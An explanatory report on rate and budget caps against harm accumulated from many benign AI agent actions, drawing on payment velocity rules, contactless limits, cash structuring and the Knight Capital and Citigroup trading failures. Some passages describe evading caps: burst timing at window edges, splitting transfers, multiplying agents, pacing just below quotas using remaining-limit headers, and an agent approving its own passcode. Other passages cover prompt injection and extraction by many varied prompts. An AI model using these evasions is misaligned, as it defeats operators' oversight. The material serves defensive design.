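# Budget and rate caps against harm built from many harmless agent actions

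## How harmless steps add up to harm, and what a cap can limit

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as buying things, writing files or calling other services. Companies give agents standing permission for routine work, and actions within that permission can add up to harm. Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records because it needs them to answer customers' questions. Every hour, it also copies a few records that no question called for. The agent has permission to read each record, and each step looks like ordinary work, but after enough hours it has copied the whole customer database.

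*memorywire* (2026) describes a common format for the stores where agents keep what they have learned, and it documents a gap in its own limits. Each call can fetch at most 1,000 records, but nothing limits how often a caller may call, so anyone who holds the right agent identifier can extract everything that agent stored. The system logs each call, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't prevent the extraction. Version 0.2 is due to add a read budget for each agent.

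### Why a check on each action passes every step

A check on a single action can consider only who is asking, for what, and how much. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) shows this limitation with two rules for a team's money transfers. The first denies any transfer above 10 credits, but an agent can still move 360 credits by sending 9 credits forty times. The second adds each new transfer to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and compares the total with the team's limit. Unlike the first, it needs a trustworthy record of past spending.

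The order of an agent's past actions matters too. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Google. Its rules can require an agent to look up a transaction before sending a refund, and to send the refund to someone who appears in that lookup. Such rules constrain the order of actions but do not by themselves limit how often an action is repeated, and the same rule language has an operator that permits a call any number of times.

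Harm from innocent-looking steps is common in tests. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. After excluding runs in which the model failed or refused needlessly, it found that a sequence of actions that each looked benign led to harm in 21.0% of runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model. The tasks had hazards built into them, so these figures are not rates for everyday work. They also include harm from short combinations of actions, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending it out. Caps are meant for harm that grows with repetition, so they do little against harm that takes only two steps.

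### Kinds of cap, and the choices behind them

An action cap limits how many actions of one kind an agent may take, say 20 refunds. A budget cap limits a running total, such as money spent, bytes sent or expected loss. A rate cap limits how much may happen per unit of time, for instance 100 records an hour.

Whoever writes a cap has four choices to make. The first is what to count. The second is the scope, meaning the party whose actions the cap adds together: a session, an agent, an account, a customer or a whole organisation. The third is the window, the period over which the cap counts before old events drop out or the count restarts. The fourth is what happens at the limit. A hard cap stops the next action, while a soft cap only warns someone or asks for confirmation. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, calls the first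 three the quota unit, the quota partition and the time window.

The choices differ widely across three existing rules. The US rule on large cash transactions is in *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The AI company Anthropic publishes its limits on customers who call its models in *Rate limits*. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides which tool calls an agent may make.

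| Rule | What it counts | Scope | Window | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reporting | Dollars of cash paid in or out | One person, across all of a bank's domestic branches | One business day | A reporting duty applies above $10,000 |
| Spending on models | Dollars | Customer organisation | Calendar month | Requests fail until the next month begins |
| Tool calls through the gateway | Permitted calls to one tool | Workspace | Fixed window | The gateway denies the call |

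A cap can limit only what it counts. Anthropic's per-minute limits on input text exclude most text already stored from earlier requests. If four fifths of the input is stored text, a limit of 2 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute lets 10 million through. This exclusion is deliberate and harmless when the aim is to share out computing capacity, but a similar exclusion in a cap meant to limit harm would leave a route uncapped. The gateway described in *aiAuthZ* does not count calls it denies, so an attacker cannot use up a budget by sending requests that were bound to fail.

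Scope is harder to get right, because it depends on recognising which actions belong to the same party. The cash rule adds up transactions "by or on behalf of any person", but only where the bank knows they are connected. If the scope is wide, one runaway agent can use up the allowance of everyone who shares it. To limit this, Anthropic lets a customer set lower limits for individual workspaces within the organisation's limit. An organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute might limit one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

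### Fixed windows, sliding windows and the token bucket

The simplest window is a fixed one, where a counter resets to zero at set times. If a cap of 100 records an hour resets on the hour, an agent can read 100 records at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. It has then read 200 records within two minutes without exceeding the cap in either hour. *Bucket algorithms*, from the documentation of the software library rate-control, warns of this effect. That library starts a window at the first request instead of at a set clock time, which moves the boundary but does not remove it.

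A sliding window counts events over the full hour before each new request. The exact version stores the time of every event and never admits more than 100 in any 60 minutes, but it needs much more storage and processing. The network company Cloudflare chose an estimate instead. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the last 60 seconds fall in the previous minute, so the estimate is 0.75 × 42 + 18 = 49.5, and one more request would exceed the limit.

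The estimate assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spaced. If a client sends 50 requests in the last second of a minute, the estimate falls to 37.5 by 15 seconds into the next minute, and the client can send 12 more, for a total of 62 in about 16 seconds. Ordinary traffic rarely follows this pattern. Cloudflare checked 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found wrong decisions on 0.003% of them, but someone who knows the formula could time their requests this way on purpose.

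The token bucket works without a reset. Imagine a bucket that holds at most 100 tokens and gains 10 a minute, with any overflow lost. Each action removes one token. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait or fail. An agent that starts with a full bucket can take 100 actions at once and then 10 a minute, which comes to 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 in the first hour. It cannot do better, because every token it spends was either in the bucket at the start (at most 100) or arrived during the hour (at most 600). *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves the general form:

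total ≤ refill rate × time + bucket capacity

The initial burst counts only once, so the same bucket allows at most 14,500 actions over 24 hours, rather than the 16,800 that 700 an hour would add up to. Anthropic uses token buckets for its rate limits, alongside the monthly spending cap.

A service can also combine limits over two time windows. Polli and colleagues give the example of a service that allows 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day. The minute limit alone would permit 144,000 requests a day. With the daily limit added, a client at full speed uses up its daily allowance in ten minutes.

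### Speed, totals and the general bound

A rate cap limits how fast an agent can act, but not how much it can do in total. Under a cap of 100 records an hour, an agent can copy 2,400 records a day. It could copy a company's entire database of 60,000 customers in 25 days without exceeding the cap.

The arithmetic generalises. In one window, one counted party can do at most what the cap allows. Several parties can do at most that amount each, and they can do it again in every window. So

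total ≤ cap × number of counted parties × number of windows

For fixed windows, every window that the period overlaps counts in full, so two minutes spanning the turn of the hour can allow 100 × 1 × 2 = 200 records. For token buckets, the matching bound is the number of parties × (refill rate × time + capacity).

A cap limits the number of units it counts, but each unit can be large. If *memorywire* added a limit of 100 calls an hour and still allowed 1,000 records per call, a caller could fetch 100,000 records an hour. An attacker can get around a size limit on single items by splitting a large transfer into pieces that each stay under the limit. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the group APT28 cut stolen archives into chunks smaller than 1 MB. Another group, LuminousMoth, split files to get past a 5 MB limit.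 Splitting does not get around a cap on total bytes if all the pieces count towards the same total.

Anyone who can create more agents can get around a cap that applies to each agent separately. Fifty agents, each allowed 100 records an hour, can copy 3.6 million records in 30 days. If they share a single allowance of 100 an hour, they can copy 72,000. Even a shared cap can fail when agents act at the same moment. In an example from Peng and Wu, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each ask to spend 1 more. The system checks both requests before recording either transfer, so it approves both and the team ends up spending 11. A system can prevent this by reserving part of the budget before an action runs.

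The total still grows with each new window until someone notices or withdraws the permission. A longer window slows this growth but does not stop it. Anthropic's highest standard tier has a cap of $200,000 a month, which allows $2.4 million over a year. A budget that never refills does limit the total for the party it covers, but it also stops that party's legitimate work when it runs out.

### False blocks and missed harm

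A cap can fail by stopping a legitimate action, which is a false block, or by not preventing harm, which is missed harm. With everything else fixed, lowering the cap reduces missed harm but causes more false blocks, so the choice of cap depends on how serious each failure is.

A rate cap can block honest users and miss harm even when it counts correctly. Cloudflare's sliding-window estimate did well in the company's test, where it blocked no source that was under its threshold and let through three that were over theirs by less than 15%. But under a limit of 50 requests a minute, an honest customer who makes 60 in a busy minute is still blocked, and a thief who makes 40 a minute is not. Better counting cannot fix either case, because the threshold measures the volume of requests rather than their purpose, which is what the operator cares about.

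### Three causes of accumulation

Sometimes harmless actions add up to harm because of a fault, as when an agent misreads an error message and retries all night, or gets stuck in a loop. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns of agents that use paid computation each cycle without getting closer to finishing. An agent stuck this way isn't trying to stay under a limit, so an operator can catch it with a hard cap set well above normal use.

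An outside attacker adapts their requests to get around defenses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a customer support agent 10,000 slightly different prompts, each asking it to complete a sentence from a confidential tax audit. Each answer reveals a fragment, and the attacker combines the fragments to rebuild much of the document. The paper also advises operators to watch for request volumes that keep approaching a quota without exceeding it. Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read, so that the company's own agent takes the harmful steps using the permissions it already has.

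The remaining cause is an agent that pursues a goal its operators did not set. It already holds valid credentials, so it does not need to break in, and it may know the limits precisely. Anthropic's service includes the current limit, the amount remaining and the time of the next refill in its responses, and the *aiAuthZ* gateway returns a reason with every decision. Ordinary software needs this information to pace itself, but an agent could use it to stay just below the cap. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they work against their operators, plan for this case. The number of time windows matters most here, because such an agent can stay under an hourly cap for as long as its permission lasts.

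## Card payments: setting a limit between false blocks and missed fraud

A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers does not know which still work, so the thief tries them on an online shop's payment page and keeps those that go through. The payments industry calls this carding. Each attempt looks like a customer typing in a card. Real customers' attempts also fail, because people mistype numbers and cards expire, so a single attempt gives little evidence of fraud. A velocity rule instead counts attempts and acts when too many arrive within a short time from what looks like the same source.

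Shops have a strong reason to set the limit in such a rule carefully, because both kinds of error cost money. A false block loses the shop a sale and perhaps a customer, and somebody has to pay for each missed fraud.

### A velocity rule taken apart

Braintree is a payment gateway owned by PayPal. It passes card details from online shops towards the banks that approve or refuse each payment. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* explains how shops can write velocity rules for Braintree. In the first example, Braintree rejects card verifications when seven or more with the same customer email occur within 15 minutes. Carders want to know whether a card is valid, and a verification checks this without charging the card.

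The rule is a hard cap on the number of verifications per email address in a 15-minute window. It blocks the attempt that reaches the threshold, so six verifications pass and the seventh fails, along with any others until the window ends. The count then returns to zero, so an attacker can get about a dozen attempts through around the reset, as with any fixed window.

The rule allows 6 × 4 × 24 = 576 verifications a day for one email address. Braintree lets a shop lengthen the window to at most 178 minutes, but six attempts per window still come to almost 50 a day. The rule slows carding considerably, but it does not stop a carder who is patient or has many email addresses.

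### Which identifiers to count

Email addresses cost almost nothing, so shops also count by things that are harder to change. *Payment fraud detection*, guidance from another payment company, Stripe, lists the card, the internet address and the device as common choices. Braintree can count by twelve fields, including the billing postal code, the card number and the shop's own customer ID, but not by device or internet address.

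| What the rule counts by | Honest activity that also raises the count | What an attacker needs for a fresh count |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | One person adding several cards to a new account | A new address |
| Card number | A customer retyping a mistyped security code | Another stolen card |
| Device or internet address | A family or an office sharing one connection | Another device or connection |
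| Billing postal code | Neighbours buying from the same shop | A different postal code, which may not match the card |

Half of Braintree's fields count repeats of one thing, such as attempts on a single card. The rest count different values, such as how many different cards one customer ID has tried. A customer who mistypes the security code of their own card four times adds four to the number of attempts but only one to the number of different cards. A carder working through a list of cards adds one to both with every try. A shop can therefore set a low threshold on different cards per customer without blocking people who mistype their details. That threshold doesn't catch someone making many attempts on one card, so the shop also needs a rule that counts attempts per card number.

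Each Braintree rule counts a single field, but a shop can run as many rules as it likes, and a payment has to pass all of them. Rules on the email address, card and postal code together force an attacker to change all three at the same time. False blocks also add up. If four rules each block 0.5% of honest customers, with little overlap, together they block nearly 2%.

A rule can also fail because the data it needs is missing. Many fields are optional in Braintree, and PayPal tells shops to make sure their transactions include every field their rules rely on. If a shop lets people pay without giving an email address, the email rule has nothing to count.

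However good a shop's rules are, they count only what happens at that shop. In research led from Newcastle University, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, found that counting across all merchants caught what separate merchant limits missed. Each limit can work as intended while the total across merchants keeps growing, just as a company's fleet of agents can overspend when every agent has its own allowance. A single merchant can't fix this because it doesn't see the other merchants' traffic, so a party in the middle, such as the card network, has to keep the shared count. But a false block by the network could stop the card everywhere, while a false block by a shop stops only one purchase.

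### Choosing the number

PayPal offers no formula for the threshold. It advises shops whose customers often buy several times in quick succession to raise both the threshold and the time window. Only the higher threshold helps those customers. A longer window gives them more time to reach the threshold, and PayPal itself notes that adding minutes makes a rule more likely to trigger.

Its advice on testing is sounder. A new rule should at first only email the shop, which makes it a soft cap. One of PayPal's examples sends an alert when five or more transactions with the same customer ID occur within five minutes. The shop looks up the payments in the alert, refunds any that seem fraudulent, and switches the rule to rejection once it works as intended. During the trial every flagged payment still goes through, so the shop can find out later which ones were honest. After the switch, it no longer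 learns how the payments it rejects would have turned out. It also can't exempt one good customer from a rejecting rule without turning the rule off for everyone.

Once a shop has estimated both error rates, it can compare caps by their expected cost. In this invented example, a payment company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are under attack, and must choose between two caps on attempts per account. A cap of 5 blocks 2% of honest accounts and misses 5% of attacked ones. A cap of 10 blocks 0.2% of honest accounts and misses 20% of attacked ones.

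Among 999,000 honest accounts, the cap of 5 causes 19,980 false blocks and the cap of 10 causes 1,998, a difference of 17,982. The tighter cap misses 50 attacks and the looser one misses 200, so the tighter cap catches 150 more. That is about 120 extra false blocks for each extra attack caught, so the tighter cap is worth using only if a missed attack costs more than about 120 times as much as a false block.

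The table also includes the option of no cap. It counts the loss from one false block as 1 and uses three different values for the loss from a miss.

| Cap | False blocks | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 120 | Total cost if a miss costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 1,998 | 200 | 11,998 | 25,998 | 61,998 |
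| 5 | 19,980 | 50 | 22,480 | 25,980 | 34,980 |

The loose cap of 10 is easy to justify because it prevents 800 misses while causing 1,998 false blocks. That makes it better than no cap if a miss does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false block. A tighter cap would block many more honest people for each additional attack it caught, because the attacks that get past a cap of 10 look more like honest use.

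In general, the cost of a cap is

(honest accounts × false-block rate × cost of a false block) + (attacked accounts × miss rate × cost of a miss)

and the best cap is the one with the lowest total. Moving to a tighter cap is worth it when

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block > added false blocks ÷ prevented misses

The right-hand side depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In the example, there are 999 honest accounts for each attacked one. Tightening the cap raises the false-block rate by 1.8 percentage points and lowers the miss rate by 15 points, so the right-hand side is 999 × 1.8 ÷ 15, again about 120. If 10,000 accounts were under attack instead of 1,000, with the same error rates, it would fall to about 12. A cap that is far too strict for a quiet month can therefore be right during a wave of attacks, which is a reason to adjust the cap as the attack rate changes.

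### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation needs measured error rates, and false blocks are hard to measure. Fraud can show up in disputes, although Stripe notes that a dispute may arrive only weeks after the payment. An honest customer whose payment is refused may leave, and the shop cannot always tell why, so public figures on wrongly refused payments are scarce. In a hypothetical example from Stripe, 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and a system wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones, so wrongly blocked payments outnumber fraudulent ones by ten to one.

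Small errors in the rates can change the decision. If the cap of 5 in the invented example blocked 3% of honest accounts instead of 2%, the tighter cap would be the better choice only if a miss cost more than about 186 times as much as a false block. A company that estimated the ratio at 150 would then have wrongly chosen the tighter cap.

Losses also have to be bounded, because the calculation uses the average harm per miss, and one enormous loss can dominate an average. Suppose that of the 150 prevented misses, 149 would each have done as much harm as 20 false blocks, and the last as much as 50,000. The average is then about 353 false blocks, which justifies the tighter cap even though nearly every miss does far too little harm to justify it. If nobody can say how bad the worst miss might be, there is no usable average. Card fraud fits the method fairly well because an account has a balance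 or a credit limit, a bank can cancel the card, and stolen money, unlike stolen data, can be refunded to the victim.

The weakest assumption is that attackers won't change their behavior once the cap is in place. The miss rates of 5% and 20% are for attackers who don't know the limit. If all 1,000 attackers learn it and stay just under it, both caps miss all of them. The tighter cap still limits each account to 5 attempts per window instead of 10, but attackers can make up the difference by using twice as many accounts. The company is then accepting false blocks to slow the attack down, and the estimated miss rates no longer help it choose a cap. Stripe calls velocity checks brittle because a rule tuned to last month's attack may miss this month's.

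The formula evaluates an account once, using the count from a single window. Evidence that builds up over weeks needs a different kind of threshold.

### Making false blocks cheaper

A company can also leave the threshold alone and reduce the harm of a false block. In *How to reduce false positive risk declines*, the payment company Checkout.com suggests that instead of refusing a suspicious payment, a shop can have a person review it, offer the customer another way to pay, or ask for extra verification such as a one-time passcode. It also suggests keeping a list of trusted repeat customers and making exceptions for them in velocity checks.

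In the invented example, suppose the company sets the cap at 5 and responds with an extra check instead of a refusal. The check burdens an honest customer a tenth as much as a refusal, and 10% of attackers get past it. The 19,980 honest customers who reach the cap then bear the equivalent of 1,998 refusals, the same burden as a cap of 10 with outright refusal. Of the 950 attackers who reach the cap, 95 pass the check, and another 50 never reach the cap, so the company misses 145 attackers, compared with 200 under the cap of 10. The lower cap with a check is therefore better however much a miss costs, but it loses this advantage if more than about 16% of attackers can pass the check.

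Soft responses can also fail. A thief who takes over a trusted customer's account also gets that customer's exceptions. Human review works only while reviewers keep up, and Stripe warns that a slow queue delays legitimate customers or leaves fraud unreviewed. When an AI agent shops on someone's behalf, a passcode may not show that a person approved the purchase, because an agent that can read its owner's email or text messages can enter the code itself.

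### Contactless limits and the reset by PIN

EU law sets a soft cap on contactless card payments. The law normally requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something the customer knows, such as a PIN, something they hold, such as the card, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Tapping a card proves only that someone holds it. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's 2018 technical standards, lets banks accept taps anyway if each payment is at most €50. The payments since the last full authentication must also either total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

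A bank has to apply only one of the running limits, according to *Contactless payments at point of sale* from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator. A bank that counts payments may let through five taps of €50, or €250 in total. A bank that adds up the amounts may let through any number of small taps that total no more than €150. Either bank may ask for a PIN sooner if it suspects fraud.

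According to the EBA, the five-payment limit counts only payments that the bank has executed, so a refused tap does not count toward it. This suits the limit's purpose, because someone with a stolen card does damage only through payments that succeed. Velocity rules also count failed attempts, because these are part of the evidence against a carder.

Only a PIN or some other full authentication resets the count. A thief who doesn't know the PIN can't get a new allowance by waiting, so the loss from tapping a stolen card stays at a few hundred euros. The honest cardholder only has to enter four digits to continue. An operator could give an AI agent the same kind of cap, so that only a person's approval refills the allowance. This would work only if the agent had no way to give that approval itself.

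These EU limits still apply in 2026. Negotiators have agreed on a replacement for the EU's payments law, but in the spring the law firm Arthur Cox wrote that the new law still needed formal votes and publication, followed by a 21-month transition.

Britain inherited the same structure and raised the limits. By 2025, they were £100 for one payment and either £300 in total or five payments in a row, according to *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* puts the average contactless payment at just under £18. For payments of that size, a bank that counts payments asks for a PIN after five taps, or about £90 of spending, while a bank that adds up money asks after about 16 taps. A thief who spends the maximum each time gets £500 under the payment limit and about £300 under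 the money limit. For a typical customer, then, the money limit causes fewer interruptions and also limits the worst loss more tightly, because the amount spent is a closer measure of harm than the number of payments.

### Britain hands the number to the banks

On 19 March 2026 the FCA removed all of these limits from its rules. Under the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), a bank may now accept a contactless payment without further authentication if it has identified the payment as low-risk, and it sets any limits itself. The FCA wanted to give banks more flexibility after the Prime Minister asked regulators to support economic growth. It also noted that prices had risen since it last set the limits in 2021. People who pay by phone already face no such cap, because the phone checks its owner's face, fingerprint or PIN.

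Of the 155 public submissions, 84% opposed the idea, mainly over fears of fraud. The FCA replied that these respondents assumed banks would raise or remove their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. So far, banks have mostly left their limits unchanged. UK Finance, the banking trade body, still describes a limit of £100 per payment and a PIN request after a certain number of payments or at most £300 of spending.

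Contactless fraud is low compared with card fraud generally. The FCA's *Quarterly Consultation* (2025) puts it at about 1.3p for every £100 spent, against 6p for unauthorised fraud as a whole. Losses were £41.5 million in 2023, and Computer Weekly reports £46.8 million for 2025, up 8% on the year before. These figures come from a system with caps in place, so they don't show how much fraud there would be without caps.

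The FCA modelled a bad case in which every bank raises its limits to £150 per payment and £450 in total, and banks and criminals react as they did to the 2021 increase. Fraud could then rise by as much as £31.3 million a year over three years. The FCA calls this a 131% increase on the current rate, which implies a base of about £24 million, well below the published totals. It considers the scenario highly unlikely, partly because many more people now pay by phone.

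The FCA did not quantify the benefit of fewer PIN requests, because it expected banks to keep their limits at first and to change them only where they gained from doing so. If, for illustration, typing a PIN takes 5p worth of a customer's time, the higher limits would have to save 626 million PIN entries a year to offset £31.3 million of extra fraud. The reduction in PIN entries might be modest, because 82% of contactless payments are already below £25 and more than 90% are below £50.

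Banks have a financial reason to be careful with their new freedom. They must refund customers for unauthorised payments, with some exceptions, so they pay for most of the fraud that their limits let through. Much of the burden of an unnecessary PIN request falls on the customer and on the shop, where the queue slows down. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to set the cap too low. Changing the limit is also expensive, because many card terminals in British shops decline contactless payments at £100 and would need reprogramming.

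Most large high street banks let customers choose a personal limit, and many people told the FCA that they wanted one. But industry feedback suggests that fewer than 1% of customers who have the option use it, so the bank's default is in practice the cap for nearly everyone.

### Splitting cash below a published threshold

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports in the United States is public, which invites people to split transactions. A person with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000. Banks add up related deposits only within a single day, so the rule catches all three if they are made on the same day but not if they are made on three different days. US law closes part of that gap by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the threshold had not moved with inflation since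 the 1970s. A fixed threshold catches more ordinary business as prices rise. The number of reports has grown by about 62% since 2002, and law enforcement used only a small portion of them. Banks told the GAO that the requirements for adding transactions together were sometimes unclear, and some agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no help. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July 2026 that the $10,000 threshold was still in force. A bill, the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, set a lower threshold near the Mexican border. Its *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) required certain money services businesses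 there to report cash transactions from $1,000 upwards, so a person with $27,000 would need at least 28 transactions to stay below the threshold, instead of three.

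## Securities trading: limits on total exposure after Knight Capital

Splitting cash deposits to avoid a report takes days, but trading software can send hundreds of orders a second, so a fault can build up ruinous exposure before anyone understands what is happening. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In about 45 minutes, its software made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated.

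### How 212 orders became four million trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS received each customer's order as a "parent" and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to fill it.

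Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

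Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which caused the old Power Peg code to run there too.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per order, averaging roughly 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and having sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results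 in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### Why the order checks passed and the limit did nothing

Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 customer orders passed because they were genuine. The fault occurred after this check, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would have been a budget cap for each parent order, so that if a customer asked for 500 shares, the router could trade no more than 500. The old counter had enforced this limit until Knight moved it.

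SMARS had a price check that kept child orders within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. It could not stop a flood of orders at ordinary prices. It also did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were due to trade in the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

Knight's systems put trades they could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order into the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. If they grew steadily, they passed the limit within the first second.

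Nothing happened when positions reached the limit, because Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control that could stop orders. Staff monitored positions with PMON, a tool that showed trades only after they had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the position building when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources.

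Certain strategies in one Knight trading group already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. A similar cap linking the 33 Account to SMARS would have prevented most of the damage, but the account counted completed trades, so orders already sent could still have been filled after the limit was reached. At the average pace, each second of delay would have added about $2.5 million to Knight's exposure.

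### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) in 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. Its last compliance date was in November 2011, so it fully applied to Knight. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must run these financial controls itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

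The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to count orders as they enter them, not only completed trades as some firms wanted, because fast software can build up exposure very quickly. Each order uses up part of the limit before it trades. Some strategies place many orders and complete few, so counting every order in full would block harmless trading. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders by how likely they are to trade. If a firm has $100 million in open orders and 5% of them usually trade, the broker might count $5 million. The discount is least reliable during a malfunction or a crash, when the limit matters most, because far more orders may trade than usual. For this reason, the SEC tells brokers to keep checking their models.

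A customer's total exposure limit has to cover every exchange the customer can reach. A broker may divide the limit, for example by splitting $1 million into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. Each share can then be enforced without data from the other exchanges, but a $300,000 order at one exchange is blocked even if the customer has used none of the other four shares. An organisation that gives each of its AI agents a fixed share of one loss budget can likewise block an action that the total budget would allow.

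The rule contains no dollar figures. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the dollar limit to the broker's business judgement, but the broker must be able to show why it chose that number and how it meaningfully limits exposure. The document also rules out letting an excessive order through and cancelling it at once, because the order might trade before it is cancelled.

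Before the rule took effect, Knight's review concluded that the firm complied. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. In October 2011 a trading desk generated prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the immediate cause but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

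A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. The *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large banks, describes such a case at Citigroup in London. In January 2021, technicians switched off some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May, the software began generating about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and it had produced 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. The exchange noticed first because the disabled check sent no alerts. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems separately and never following an order through all of them.

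### A hard block and a warning on the same order

A year later, Citigroup's London office mistakenly entered one enormous order, rather than many small ones that added up. The order ran into both hard and soft caps, so the case shows what each type stopped.

On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader checked the total, but the price feed was down and the software had used −1 as the price, so the screen showed −58 million, which looked right to the trader.

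The order system had hard blocks at $2 billion or 200 million shares for any one stock. It also had soft blocks, which a trader could override, at $50 million per stock, 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. All the resulting messages appeared in one window with 711 lines, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom and gave no figure because market data was missing. A second window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

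The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the basket through the bank's systems:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader overrode the warnings and sent the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system refused some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
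| Automatic controls suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after sending them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The trading software helped limit the loss by spreading the sales over the whole day, which acted as a rate cap and gave the trader time to notice.

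The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without breaching the limit of $2 billion per stock. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the basket's total value, set at $4 billion. That was about 69 times the intended order but less than 1% of the mistaken one, so even this cap would have stopped the whole basket. London adopted the same cap eleven days after the error. It also cut the limit per stock to $250 million, which on its own would still have allowed a 349-stock basket to reach $87 billion.

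The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered failings over four years, including the duplicate-order incident.

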